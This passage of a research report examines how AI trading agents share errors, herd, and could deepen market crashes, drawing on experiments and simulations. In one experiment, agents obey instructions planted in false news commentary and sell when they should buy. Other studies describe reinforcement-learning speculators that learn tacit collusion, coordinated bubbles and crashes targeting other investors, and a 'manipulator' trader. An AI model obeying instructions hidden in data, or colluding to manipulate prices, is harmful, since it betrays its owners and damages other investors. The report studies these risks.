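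Trading agents can act alike without herding, which means copying other traders. Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. They also cite a study in which models copied analysts' ratings in their prompts. Thousands of agents that ignore one another can therefore still make the same trade if they have all read the same analyst's report.

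### Errors that models share

The largest measurements of shared errors come from exam questions. Kim and colleagues used the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most right answers. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

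The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they had different developers and designs. Models from the same company also agreed more, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger.

These percentages are not correlations, so they can't replace r in the formula for the effective number. Shared training also may not be the cause, since some wrong answers are tempting to anybody. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed on a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because one wrong option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

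A model that is right when all the others are wrong would lose a majority vote, but in a market it can still buy what the others sell. How much this helps depends on its capital, since one agent with $1,700 cannot correct the price of a large company's stock.

Complete agreement on a wrong answer is much rarer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on only one of these, and 36 did so on six more.

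Copies of one model are more alike than models from different developers. Begin and colleagues had ten copies of the small Llama model bet on the answers to their questions in a prediction market. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were equivalent to about 1.5. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, a difference well within the margin of error. But these were factual questions with two possible answers, and questions about misconceptions may make models look more alike than they are on other subjects.

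McClellan's study is closer to trading. In March 2025, eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China predicted the prices of nine companies' shares and two index funds, from one day to one year ahead. The median correlation was positive for every pair of models, and it was close to 1 for five of the eight models. The models with the lowest correlations also scored lowest on a mathematics test.

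McClellan measured how similar the models' predictions were, not their errors. Every model received the same previous price and economic figures, so even independent forecasters would have agreed to some extent. If all eight models predict that a $100 share will cost $101 and it does, their agreement does no harm.

### Seven models in 64 trading scenarios

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So, De Simone, Pozniak and Lo, September 2026) distinguishes useful agreement between agents from other agreement. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, the part of an agent's buying that responds to the $20 gap pushes the price towards fundamental value. The rest of its trade may reflect recent price trends, analysts' views or its own holdings.

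The 64 scenarios varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and Ross and colleagues averaged the answers. They then removed each model's response to the gap and correlated what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

More capable models judged more alike, whether capability was measured by a knowledge and reasoning exam or by a ranking based on users' votes. Differences in capability explained around half of the variation in similarity between pairs of models. Whether two models came from the same provider made no statistically significant difference, so mixing providers might not make judgments more varied.

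The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, and the variance of the average remainder across a very large group could not fall below 0.010. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

These results are uncertain because they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the link with capability. A sample this small could also easily miss a provider effect as modest as the one Kim and colleagues found among thousands of pairs. Averaging five answers removes some of the random variation that would make real agents' single trades differ. The models, which included GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and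 Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also older or smaller than some that trading agents were using by October 2026, such as GPT-5.5.

Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models may detect the same patterns in their inputs, or that preference tuning may make them respond alike. The researchers did not test either explanation.

### Sound information and false commentary

A higher correlation doesn't necessarily make prices less accurate, because the floor, σ² × r, can still fall if better models make smaller errors. Suppose older models have errors of $10 and a correlation of 0.3, while newer ones have errors of $6 and a correlation of 0.5. The floor on the average error, which is the square root of σ² × r, is about $5.50 for the older models and $4.20 for the newer ones.

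Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its fundamental value rose from $100 to $120 about a third of the way through and dropped to $90 after another third. Copies of one model traded alongside noise traders, who placed random orders. The agents saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise signal of the fundamental value. Each round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between buying and selling.

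Replacing noise traders with agents steadily reduced the average gap between price and fundamental value. The agents that placed larger orders in response to a mispricing corrected it better, as the middle columns of the table show for markets made up only of agents.

| Model | Order size per $1 of mispricing | Average pricing error | Orders in the right direction under false commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
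| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |

The last column comes from a different experiment. In every round, all the agents read eight comments claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30%. If the asset was worth $120 and cost $100, an agent that believed the comments would value it at less than $100 and sell when it should have bought. When every trader was an agent, pricing errors reached five to seven times those in a market with only noise traders. When the agents read ordinary mixed commentary instead, every order was in the right direction.

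The comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate, which a false news story would rarely do, so the agents did not all misjudge the asset of their own accord. The experiment therefore partly measures how readily models follow instructions in their news feed. The evidence is also limited to three models, with five runs of each condition in the first experiment and three in the second.

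The simulated market maker was also unrealistic because it always offered to buy and sell at a fixed spread of 0.5%, whereas real market makers withdraw or lower their bids in a crash. Agents could always sell, so the experiments show how shared errors distort prices but not whether a seller would find a buyer.

The agents in these markets all started with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of money or shares at about the same time. This made their trades more alike for a reason unrelated to their judgment. Ross and colleagues give it as the main reason why even different models' trades would be correlated in their simulation.

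### Why models may be wrong together in a crash

On an ordinary day, an agent may value one share too highly and another too low, so its mistakes partly offset each other. In a market-wide crash, it has to judge the same thing about nearly every share, which is whether the sellers are acting on bad news or just need cash. An agent that misreads the reason for the selling will misjudge hundreds of shares at once, and so will its copies. In De Long and colleagues' model, other traders can't diversify away this kind of market-wide mistake.

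The question trading agents face in a crash is also hard. In Begin and colleagues' market, the copies were all correct or all wrong much more often than independent forecasters would have been, and they failed together on the hard questions. Crashes are rare, so models have few examples to learn from, and developers probably train them on many of the same accounts of those crashes. A correlation measured on ordinary days may therefore understate how alike the models' errors are in a crash.

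Incomplete or false news adds to the problem. When prices fall for no clear reason, the first explanation to circulate may reach most agents within minutes. Song's results suggest that reading it would make their trades more alike, and Ross and colleagues' false commentary shows how large the agents' errors can be if the explanation is wrong. But if it is correct, for example that a large fund is selling because of a margin call, the agents may all recognize a bargain.

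People also misjudge crashes in similar ways, and neither Begin and colleagues nor Ross and colleagues compared their models with a group of people. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by language-model agents.

A shared mistake can also produce too many buyers. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) tested models on 500 stocks, with access to past prices and about 2.1 million news articles. The models predicted a gain in 69% to 76% of cases, but prices rose in only 51%. They also underestimated the size of price moves, typically forecasting 14% to 44% of the actual size, depending on the model. Agents that stayed this optimistic in a crash would be willing to buy, but they might spend all their cash after the first small drop and have none left when prices were lowest.

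## Whether AI agents buy when prices fall

An agent with cash and no rule against spending it still has to decide that a share is cheap before it buys. Ross and colleagues' agents bought an underpriced asset when they received a sound estimate of its value, but traders don't receive such estimates in a crash. Other experiments have conflicting results. Some language models buy into a fall more readily than finance professionals do, while other AI agents expect falls to continue or learn to avoid anything that has recently lost money.

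### Language models in a test designed for people

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeats a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal, good or bad, which is right 70% of the time. Traders act one at a time, in view of the others, and may buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. A computerized market maker adjusts the price after each turn. In the simplest version, where everyone has a signal, one sale lowers the price from 50 to 30 and a second lowers it to about 15.5.

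Traders say in advance what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. After a run of sales, a trader who would sell even with a good signal is herding, and one who would buy even with a bad signal is a contrarian.

Hansen and Lee replaced the traders with four language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They also ran a version in which the market maker believes there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed. The table shows the share of each kind of decision.

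| Decision | Everyone has a signal: professionals | Everyone has a signal: AI models | Market maker unsure: professionals | Market maker unsure: AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy if good, sell if bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade with either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Do nothing with either signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
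| Trade against the signal | 3% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |

The models never herded. When a model would have made the same trade whichever signal it received, that trade always went against the earlier ones. The two Claude models traded this way most often, in about 18% of their decisions when every trader had a signal.

In this experiment, contrarian trades were mistakes, even though buying as prices fall might seem helpful in a crash. In one round, the price had dropped to 15.52 and an agent chose to buy despite a bad signal. It reasoned that a bad signal leaves a 30% chance of the asset being worth 100, so the asset was worth 30. That would be right at the start of a round, but earlier sales had already lowered the chance to about 15.5%, and the bad signal lowered it further, to about 7%. The agent was willing to pay 15.52 for an asset worth about 7. In nearly two-thirds of their written explanations,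 the models valued the asset from the signal alone.

An agent that ignores other traders' sales will buy from both forced and well-informed sellers. That helps in a crash caused by margin calls, but the agent loses money when the sellers are acting on real bad news. The experiment had no forced sellers, so it can't show whether the models would recognize one.

### When selling with the herd is rational

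Herding can be the best choice when prices adjust too slowly to other people's trades. In the version with the unsure market maker, the market maker assumes that most trades are random, so two sales in a row lower the price only from 50 to about 42. A trader who receives a signal knows that something has happened, and can infer that the earlier sellers very probably had signals too. After the same two sales, this trader would value the asset at about 16. Even a good signal would raise that only to about 31, so the trader is still right to sell at 42.

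In this version, herding was the best choice in 37% of decisions, but the models never herded. Hansen and Lee then stated in the prompt when herding was optimal. With this change, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

Hansen and Lee changed the models' behavior by telling them when to follow the crowd. In separate tests, telling the models to act as professional traders who maximize their firm's profits, or as rational agents who use all available information, made little difference.

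A trading firm can't write that statement for a real market, because nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right. But if the firm tuned its agents on past profits, they might learn to sell alongside others whenever prices lag behind the news. Some agents that would have bought on their own information would then sell instead. Hansen and Lee point out that this kind of herding can bring bad news into prices sooner, but also concentrates trades and may worsen forced selling.

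### Investors who can leave a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, tested whether AI investors would abandon a sound investment for fear that others would leave first. Their simulated fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. Each investor who leaves receives 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay it. An investor who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25 × number leaving) ÷ (50 − number leaving),

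where θ, a number up to 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else leaves but only 0.79 when the other 29 do. The two choices pay the same when 20 others leave. Below a θ of 0.5 everyone should leave, and above 0.77 everyone should stay whatever the others do.

Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each action pays and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. After 500,000 rounds of practice, the Q-learners all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher.

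Anand and colleagues then replaced the steady payment with a gamble that had the same average. The fund's investments now returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The Q-learners still left the fund when θ was below about 0.85, although the change shouldn't matter to an investor who cares only about the average.

The change results from how they learn. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying pays 1.6 on average. Each default pays nothing and lowers a Q-learner's estimate of that average by 10%, so five defaults in a row would reduce it to about 0.94, less than the certain 1 from leaving. The chance of five straight defaults is only about 1 in 3,000, but the agent encounters each value of θ roughly 20,000 times in training. Once leaving looks better, it rarely tries staying again, so it rarely corrects its estimate. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after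 Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Random experimentation corrects such errors early in training, but the researchers reduce it over time, as developers commonly do.

A reinforcement-learning trader that has experienced a few bad crashes might likewise avoid buying fallen shares, even if buying them is profitable on average. Smaller losses weaken the effect. The Q-learners began to stay at a point about 0.2 lower when a default still paid 0.75.

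The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1. The gamble hardly affected them because they worked out the average payment. Where the right choice depended on what others did, some copies left and others stayed, even though they all had the same instructions. Their written reasoning shows that some expected everyone to choose the outcome best for the group. Others assumed each investor was equally likely to leave or stay, or prepared for the worst case.

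In another version, each copy received a slightly different private estimate of θ. All the copies now reasoned the same way and left if their estimate fell below a threshold. With θ at 0.55, these small differences led 16 to leave and 14 to stay.

A partial run does less damage than a complete one, so these results are mildly encouraging about language models. But Anand and colleagues compared the models with economic theory, not with people. Investors who stay reduce the selling in a crash, but the remaining sellers still need buyers. The study didn't test whether the models would buy, because its investors couldn't put more money into the fund.

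### Forecasts that extend a fall

Agents could buy and sell freely in the markets of *Dissecting AI Trading*. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 copies of each of two models. Every agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. The prompt stated that a share was worth exactly 14 in every round, and the experimenters redeemed all shares at 14 after round 20. The table groups the 14 models by their typical pricing error in the single-model markets. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between the price and the share's value of 14.

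| Typical pricing error | Models |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Cogito V2, Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen3-235B |
| 1 to 3 | Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick |
| 4 to 6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| 7 to 11 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B |

A model's developer is a poor predictor of how the model will trade. Meta's Llama 3.1 produced the largest errors, while its Llama 3.3 produced some of the smallest. Qwen3-235B, which ran all 3,505 cryptocurrency agents described earlier, stayed close to the stated value. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking may not hold for the models agents use now.

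The agents also forecast prices in every round, extrapolating from recent returns. After a 10% fall, they lowered their two-round return forecasts by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points and their ten-round forecasts by about 4 to 6 points. Agents with lower forecasts were less likely to buy. *Dissecting AI Trading* cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues that found the same pattern when ChatGPT forecast stock returns outside a market.

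A second habit worked in the opposite direction. Agents were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid. This resembles the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. It would slightly reduce selling after a fall, but it wouldn't by itself add buyers.

In most of the mispriced markets, the price rose well above 14 and then came back down. An agent that expected the fall to continue was often right, and one that bought early in the fall overpaid. These markets offer little evidence of what the agents would do if the price dropped below 14. In a real crash, an agent would also have no stated value to compare the price with.

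### Traders that learn from a reward

The reward that a designer chooses can turn a reinforcement-learning trader into a seller. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained traders on nearly two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. A trader could hold nothing, be half invested or be fully invested. Its basic reward was

(exposure × next return − trading cost) ÷ recent volatility − crash penalty × exposure,

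where exposure is the fraction invested and the penalty applies only during a market crash.

Suppose a fully invested trader expects a 2% gain and trading is free. If recent volatility is 1%, the first part of the reward is 2. If a crash raises volatility to 4%, that part falls to 0.5, and any crash penalty above 0.5 makes holding nothing the better choice, even if the trader expects a rebound.

Aldridge and colleagues added different terms to this reward to create three kinds of trader. The "rational arbitrageur" received extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading. One of the strongest influences on its decisions was how far the price had fallen from its seven-day high, and it reduced its holdings as the fall deepened. In two of the three currencies, one version learned to hold nothing. The "herd-follower" received a bonus for following recent price moves, so it sold by design when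 prices fell. The "manipulator" received a bonus for changing its position often, and its decisions depended mainly on short-term volatility, the time of day and its current holdings.

None of these traders bought dependably in a crash, and one sold as losses grew. But the study is a pilot with only one training run for each setup. The researchers judged the charts by eye, and the traders' orders had no effect on prices.

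### Speculators that learn not to compete

AI speculators may buy too little of an asset even when they recognize that it is underpriced. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated reinforcement-learning traders with private information about an asset. The traders learned to earn more than they could have in a competitive market, without agreement or communication.

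An example shows how this could slow a recovery. A share worth $100 has fallen to $90, every 100 shares bought raise the price by $1, and all buyers pay the final price. Many competing speculators would buy nearly 1,000 shares and bring the price back to almost $100. If they behaved like a single buyer, they would stop at 500 shares, where the price is $95 and their combined profit is highest.

Collusion arose in two ways. Some traders held back until a price move suggested that someone else had traded aggressively, then punished everyone by trading aggressively themselves. In noisier markets, collusion resulted from a learning error in which traders abandoned aggressive strategies after unlucky results and did not return to them, much as the Q-learners abandoned the fund. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) reports lower liquidity and less informative prices when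 collusion arose.

Later work by the same economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), describes speculators that can plan, pursuing long-term goals by anticipating the effects of their current actions. According to Goldstein, these agents learn to buy aggressively together, which creates a bubble, and then to sell together, which causes a crash-like reversal. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) explains that they target investors who buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall. In such a crash, the best-informed traders and the trend followers would both be selling, so other traders would have to be the first to buy.

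### AI agents as market makers

Market makers earn a spread, which gives them a reason to buy even when they expect prices to fall slightly further. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* shows how much this incentive matters. In its model, a fixed group of traders always follows the latest price move. Other traders learn from experience whether to join the trend, trade against it or stay out.

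In the paper's numerical example, the trend followers move the price by 0.3 units each round, and the price keeps its direction 62% of the time. A trader gains about 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.19 per trade before fees by joining them and loses 0.19 plus the fee by opposing them, so no trader learns to oppose them.

With a fee of 0.20, joining is profitable only when enough others join too. When 15% of the learners started out as joiners, almost all of them stopped joining. When 40% started out as joiners, 98% of the learners ended up joining, and the average run of falling prices lengthened from 2.6 rounds to 3.6.

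Buying against the trend is never profitable in this model because nothing pulls the price back to a fundamental value. In a real market, a patient agent with a good estimate of value could profit from it, though it would face the risks that Shleifer and Vishny describe. The result therefore applies best to agents that trade only on recent prices.

Paid market makers do buy in the model. If they earn 0.20 per unit and no learners join the trend, they shorten the average run of falling prices to 2.0 rounds. But they slow a fall only as it begins. They all quit once the learners who join the trend have about 1.7 times as much capital as the original trend followers, and they return only when that ratio drops below 0.7.

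Reinforcement learning can also produce a cautious market maker. In *Concentrated Liquidity Provision*, Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues (2026) trained agents to supply liquidity to cryptocurrency exchanges that set prices by formula. The agents chose the price ranges in which to offer their money and learned to avoid catastrophic losses when uncertainty was high. That protects the agent's owner, but a seller benefits only if some of the money remains on offer near the current price. There are few public tests of language models as market makers in a crash.

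### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because a falling price meant something different in each experiment. In Hansen and Lee's simplest version, every sale carried information and the price already reflected it, so buying regardless of the signal was a mistake. In the bubble markets, a falling price was usually returning to 14. Aldridge and colleagues' traders had no estimate of value and could judge a fall only by past prices. The same agent might buy in one of these settings and sell in another.

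The wording of the task also affects agents' decisions. When Hansen and Lee used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, although the instructions explained the colors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors and called the choices A and B, fewer copies of R1 chose the option equivalent to leaving. They suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious. If so, a prompt full of alarming market news could discourage an agent from buying even when the figures support it.

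Financial incentives affected the language models much less than the reinforcement-learning traders. When Hansen and Lee told the language models that the experiment's currency was worthless, or that each unit was worth £1 million, the models' trading barely changed. A modest change in a crash penalty could turn a reinforcement-learning trader from a buyer into a seller.

The agents also started from different positions. Hansen and Lee's traders had no earlier losses and could always buy one more unit. The fund investors could only stay or leave, and a fully invested cryptocurrency trader couldn't buy more however far the price fell. None faced a margin call. The experiments therefore measure whether an agent chooses to buy, or at least hold, in easier conditions than a leveraged trader faces in a crash.

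R1 and the Q-learners behaved differently in the fund experiment because of how they were trained. R1 calculated an average from stated odds, while the Q-learners had to learn it through losses. In a real crash nobody states the odds, so language models would lose part of that advantage. Language models tuned on trading rewards might also pick up some of the Q-learners' excessive caution, though none of these experiments tested such a model.

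Live trading contests would avoid the artificial tasks, but ranking agents by profit would not show which ones buy when prices fall. An agent can win a contest held during a crash by selling first and holding cash. To identify the buyers, researchers would need the time and price of each order and the agent's cash and holdings at the time.

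## What many similar agents do to a falling market

Simulations record every order, so they can show who bought during a fall, which live contests seldom do. In the autumn of 2026, two simulations put large numbers of similar agents into falling markets. Wang and Saxena simulate an hour of trading in one share, with agents that copy the measured decisions of real language models. Kohli simulates years of trading in 20 shares, with agents that manage clients' savings under automatic risk rules. In both, the agents usually make a fast fall deeper. Both also assume that somebody outside the group will buy, and much of the result depends on that assumption.

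### Three models and a losing position

Wang and Saxena first measured how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model responded to 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. A description gave recent prices and the agent's position, always 300 shares, and the model replied with an order to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions covered three companies and nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6% to +6%. The agent had just bought its shares in half of the descriptions and was already losing 3% in the rest. Half of all the descriptions also included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

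Without such a report, the models reacted very differently to falling prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its position was losing money. Gemini bought more in up to 67% of cases if it had just bought its shares, but sold in up to 33% once its position was losing money. Each percentage comes from only nine answers.

Gemini's answers are the most relevant to whether agents could buy in a crash. Its orders depended on what it had paid for the shares, which has no bearing on what they are worth. An agent that arrives with cash after a fall might buy, while a copy that has owned the shares since the morning might sell. In a crash, nearly every agent that owns the shares is losing money at the same time. The agents in *Dissecting AI Trading* were instead more likely to sell shares that had gained, so this behavior may vary between models or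 tasks.

The report of an investigation made the models behave much more alike. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, Luna sold in 77% of cases, and each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares.

### Hundreds of agents in a one-hour crash

The share in the simulated market is worth exactly $100 throughout. Every second, its price changes by

price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount.

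On a calm day, the price impact is $0.0004 per share, so one agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. The impact is set to rise up to fivefold when the price has been volatile over the last minute, to reflect how liquidity thinned as volatility rose in 2010. The buyers are "value traders", who know that the share is worth $100 and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that.

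The price stops falling when the value traders buy as fast as everybody else sells, so it settles at roughly

discount in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80.

Wang and Saxena test two large sales by an outside trader. The smaller is 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a discount of $2.50, and the simulated price fell 2.6%. The larger is 220,000 shares over five minutes, or about 733 a second. The formula gives a discount of $9.17, and the simulated price fell 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 Flash Crash.

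Up to 800 agents then join the market, each with 300 shares. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, the time a popular multi-agent design took in Wang and Saxena's tests. The agents start their cycles at different moments. Each time an agent decides, it buys or sells with the probability measured for its model, given the recent price change and its own gain or loss.

| Agents in the market | Deepest fall, smaller outside sale | Deepest fall, larger outside sale |
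|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 6.7% | 17.3% |

In the larger sale, 200 DeepSeek agents deepen the fall to 13.8% and 800 deepen it to 23.7%. With 800 Gemini agents, the fall reaches 11.6%, even though they buy part of the dip. This is probably because the simulated agents gradually switch from the answers Gemini gave with a fresh position to those it gave with a losing one. Once the price is 3% below what they paid, they follow only the losing-position answers.

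The agents do damage largely by selling quickly. Together, 400 agents own 120,000 shares, the same amount as in the smaller outside sale. But each agent sells its whole position in one order, and all of them decide within the same 240 seconds. If they all sell, they add 500 shares a second. Combined with the larger outside sale, this brings selling to 1,233 shares a second, which produces a discount of about $15.40. The simulated fall was somewhat deeper, probably because the 300-share orders arrive in random bunches while the price impact is high. An agent that considers only its own order has little reason to split it, because a single order barely moves a calm market.

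In the larger sale, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 66% of their owners' shares at least 5% below what the shares were worth. This left the owners 6.9% behind an investor who didn't sell.

Luna's agents didn't make either fall worse, but they didn't buy any of the shares on offer. They can still do harm in other situations. When a false report of an investigation reached the agents' news feeds, the price fell by about 9.6% with 400 agents running any one of the three models, compared with 0.1% with no agents.

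The DeepSeek results were far more stable than the Gemini results. Wang and Saxena had only nine answers for each situation, so they repeatedly redrew answers at random from those nine to see how much the results changed. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fall in the larger sale was mostly between 15.8% and 18.1%. With 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs in which the smaller sale grew into a fall of at least 5% ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which answers were drawn.

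The simulated agents are also wealthy by current standards. Each holds $30,000 of one company's stock, while the average Robinhood agentic account held roughly $1,700 in total. Matching 400 simulated agents would take about 7,000 such accounts, all fully invested in the same company. Wang and Saxena compare their market to that of a thinly traded stock, where such a crash currently looks most plausible.

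### Agents that manage savings

Kohli's agents follow equations instead of running a language model. Each one keeps between 30% and 90% of a client's money in shares of 20 large US companies and adjusts the mix according to its opinions. Each opinion has one part common to all models, one common to a single developer's models, and one specific to the client. Using measurements of how chatbot use is divided, Kohli calculates that the agents' opinions are about as varied as those of two independent investors, no matter how many clients there are.

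Half of the agents have a volatility target, and 30% have the rule that halves a position after a 15% loss. Every agent checks its rules daily and trades at once. Clients also consult their agents more often when prices move. A client's chance of consulting an agent on a given day is 10% if the market didn't move the day before, 25% after a typical move and 55% after a move three times as large.

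The agents' sales lower a share's price by

daily volatility × √(unabsorbed sales ÷ a normal day's trading volume).

Suppose the agents own 5% of the market and sell 8% of their holdings. Their sales equal 0.4% of the market, or about one normal day's volume. If daily volatility is 1%, prices fall 1%. If the agents owned a quarter as much, the same decision would produce a quarter of the sales but half the price fall, 0.5%. If other investors then absorb 5% of the remaining sales each day, about half are left after 14 trading days, and the price effect is still 70% of what it was, assuming volatility hasn't changed.

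Kohli's main measure is how far the agents' own trading lowers the whole market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This tail loss is 0.62% when agents hold 1% of the market, 1.41% when they hold 5% and 2.16% when they hold 15%. It grows roughly with the square root of the agents' share, mostly because the price formula uses a square root. When Kohli assumed that prices fall in proportion to sales and gave every agent a risk rule, the tail loss rose from 3.08% to 10.52% as the agents' share went from 5% to 20%.

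Kohli also simulated an older kind of robo-adviser with the same opinions as the agents. It reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on different days for different clients, and applied the risk rules only at those reviews. The agents' tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the robo-adviser's. These averages come from only three runs at each level of adoption, and the margin of error is wide. At a 5% share, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

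The problem barely shows up in ordinary volatility. Over ten simulated years, the index's annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* proves that two markets can have the same volatility and trading volume even when traders in one follow the last price move and traders in the other oppose it. In one example, the average run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods in the first market and 1.2 in the second.

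### Loop gain and the critical share

Kohli summarizes how strongly selling feeds on itself in a single number, the loop gain. It is the further price fall caused by the sales that follow an initial fall of 1%. If the loop gain is 0.5, a 2% fall leads to sales that lower the price by another 1%, then 0.5%, and so on. The total is

initial fall ÷ (1 − loop gain),

or 4% in this case. If the loop gain reaches 1, the sum has no limit.

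In the simplest version of the theory, prices fall in proportion to sales, and

loop gain = agents' share of the market × fraction of them using the rule × sales per 1% fall × price impact.

An agent following a portfolio-insurance rule sells shares as they fall. Suppose a client has $100 and wants never to have less than $80, and the rule is to keep in shares three times the difference between the client's wealth and $80. The agent starts with $60 in shares. If shares fall 10%, the holding is worth $54 and the client has $94. The rule now allows only $42 in shares, so the agent sells $12. That is $1.20 for each 1% fall, or 1.2% of the client's starting wealth.

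Suppose also that half the agents use this rule and that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%. The loop gain is then three times the agents' share of the market. With a 10% share, the loop gain is 0.3 and an initial fall of 7% grows to 10%. With a 20% share, the same initial fall grows to 17.5%. The critical share in this example is one-third of the market, where the loop gain reaches 1 and prices never stop falling.

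Kohli found no critical share in the full simulation at the adoption levels tested. Under the square-root formula, each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, so the loop gain shrinks as a sell-off grows. Even in the harsher version with proportional price impact, the estimated loop gain was only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6% larger. Most of the damage therefore came from agents reacting in the same way to the same outside shock, rather than from a spiral.

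Leveraged funds in South Korea are a real example of a much stronger loop. Sixteen began trading in May 2026, each tracking either Samsung Electronics or the chipmaker SK Hynix, and some promised investors twice the share's daily return. Suppose such a fund has $100 from investors and $100 of debt, and the share falls 10%. The shares it holds are now worth $180 and its investors' stake is $80, so it must sell $20 of shares to hold twice that stake again. It must sell around the close of trading, whatever its manager thinks of the price.

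Zhao (2026) reports in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* that the trades required of all such funds averaged 22.4% of SK Hynix's daily trading and reached 50.4% on the busiest day. Zhao estimates that the feedback raised the stock's annualized volatility from 100.0% to 136.7% over nine weeks. Outside traders contributed to this because they could predict the funds' orders. They sold earlier in the day, which enlarged both the fall and the funds' sales, and bought the shares back at the close. In markets where the loop gain is small, such traders tend to absorb the funds' orders instead, so more outside capital can either soften a forced sale or make it worse.

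### Why shared rules sell the whole market

In Kohli's simulation, agents usually act on an opinion by moving money from one share to another. If thousands of them prefer company A to company B, they buy A and sell B, and the market as a whole barely moves. A risk rule, by contrast, makes them sell both and hold cash. In runs where the agents acted more strongly on their opinions, large five-day price distortions in single shares grew from 3.90% to 4.85%, but the tail loss for the whole market hardly changed, from 1.95% to 1.86%. The tail loss also did not rise when every agent relied on a single provider.

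Shared opinions can even reduce the price drop from market-wide selling in this model, because price impact grows with the square root of unabsorbed orders. Suppose daily volatility is 1% and the agents have recently switched from B to A, leaving unabsorbed buy orders in A and sell orders in B, each worth 0.3 days of volume. A's price is up 0.55% and B's is down 0.55%. A risk rule now makes the agents sell 0.1 days' volume of each share. A's gain shrinks to 0.45% and B's loss grows to 0.63%, so the average price falls by 0.09%. Without the earlier switch, both shares would have dropped 0.32%. Relying on this benefit would be unwise because it largely disappears if prices respond in proportion to sales.

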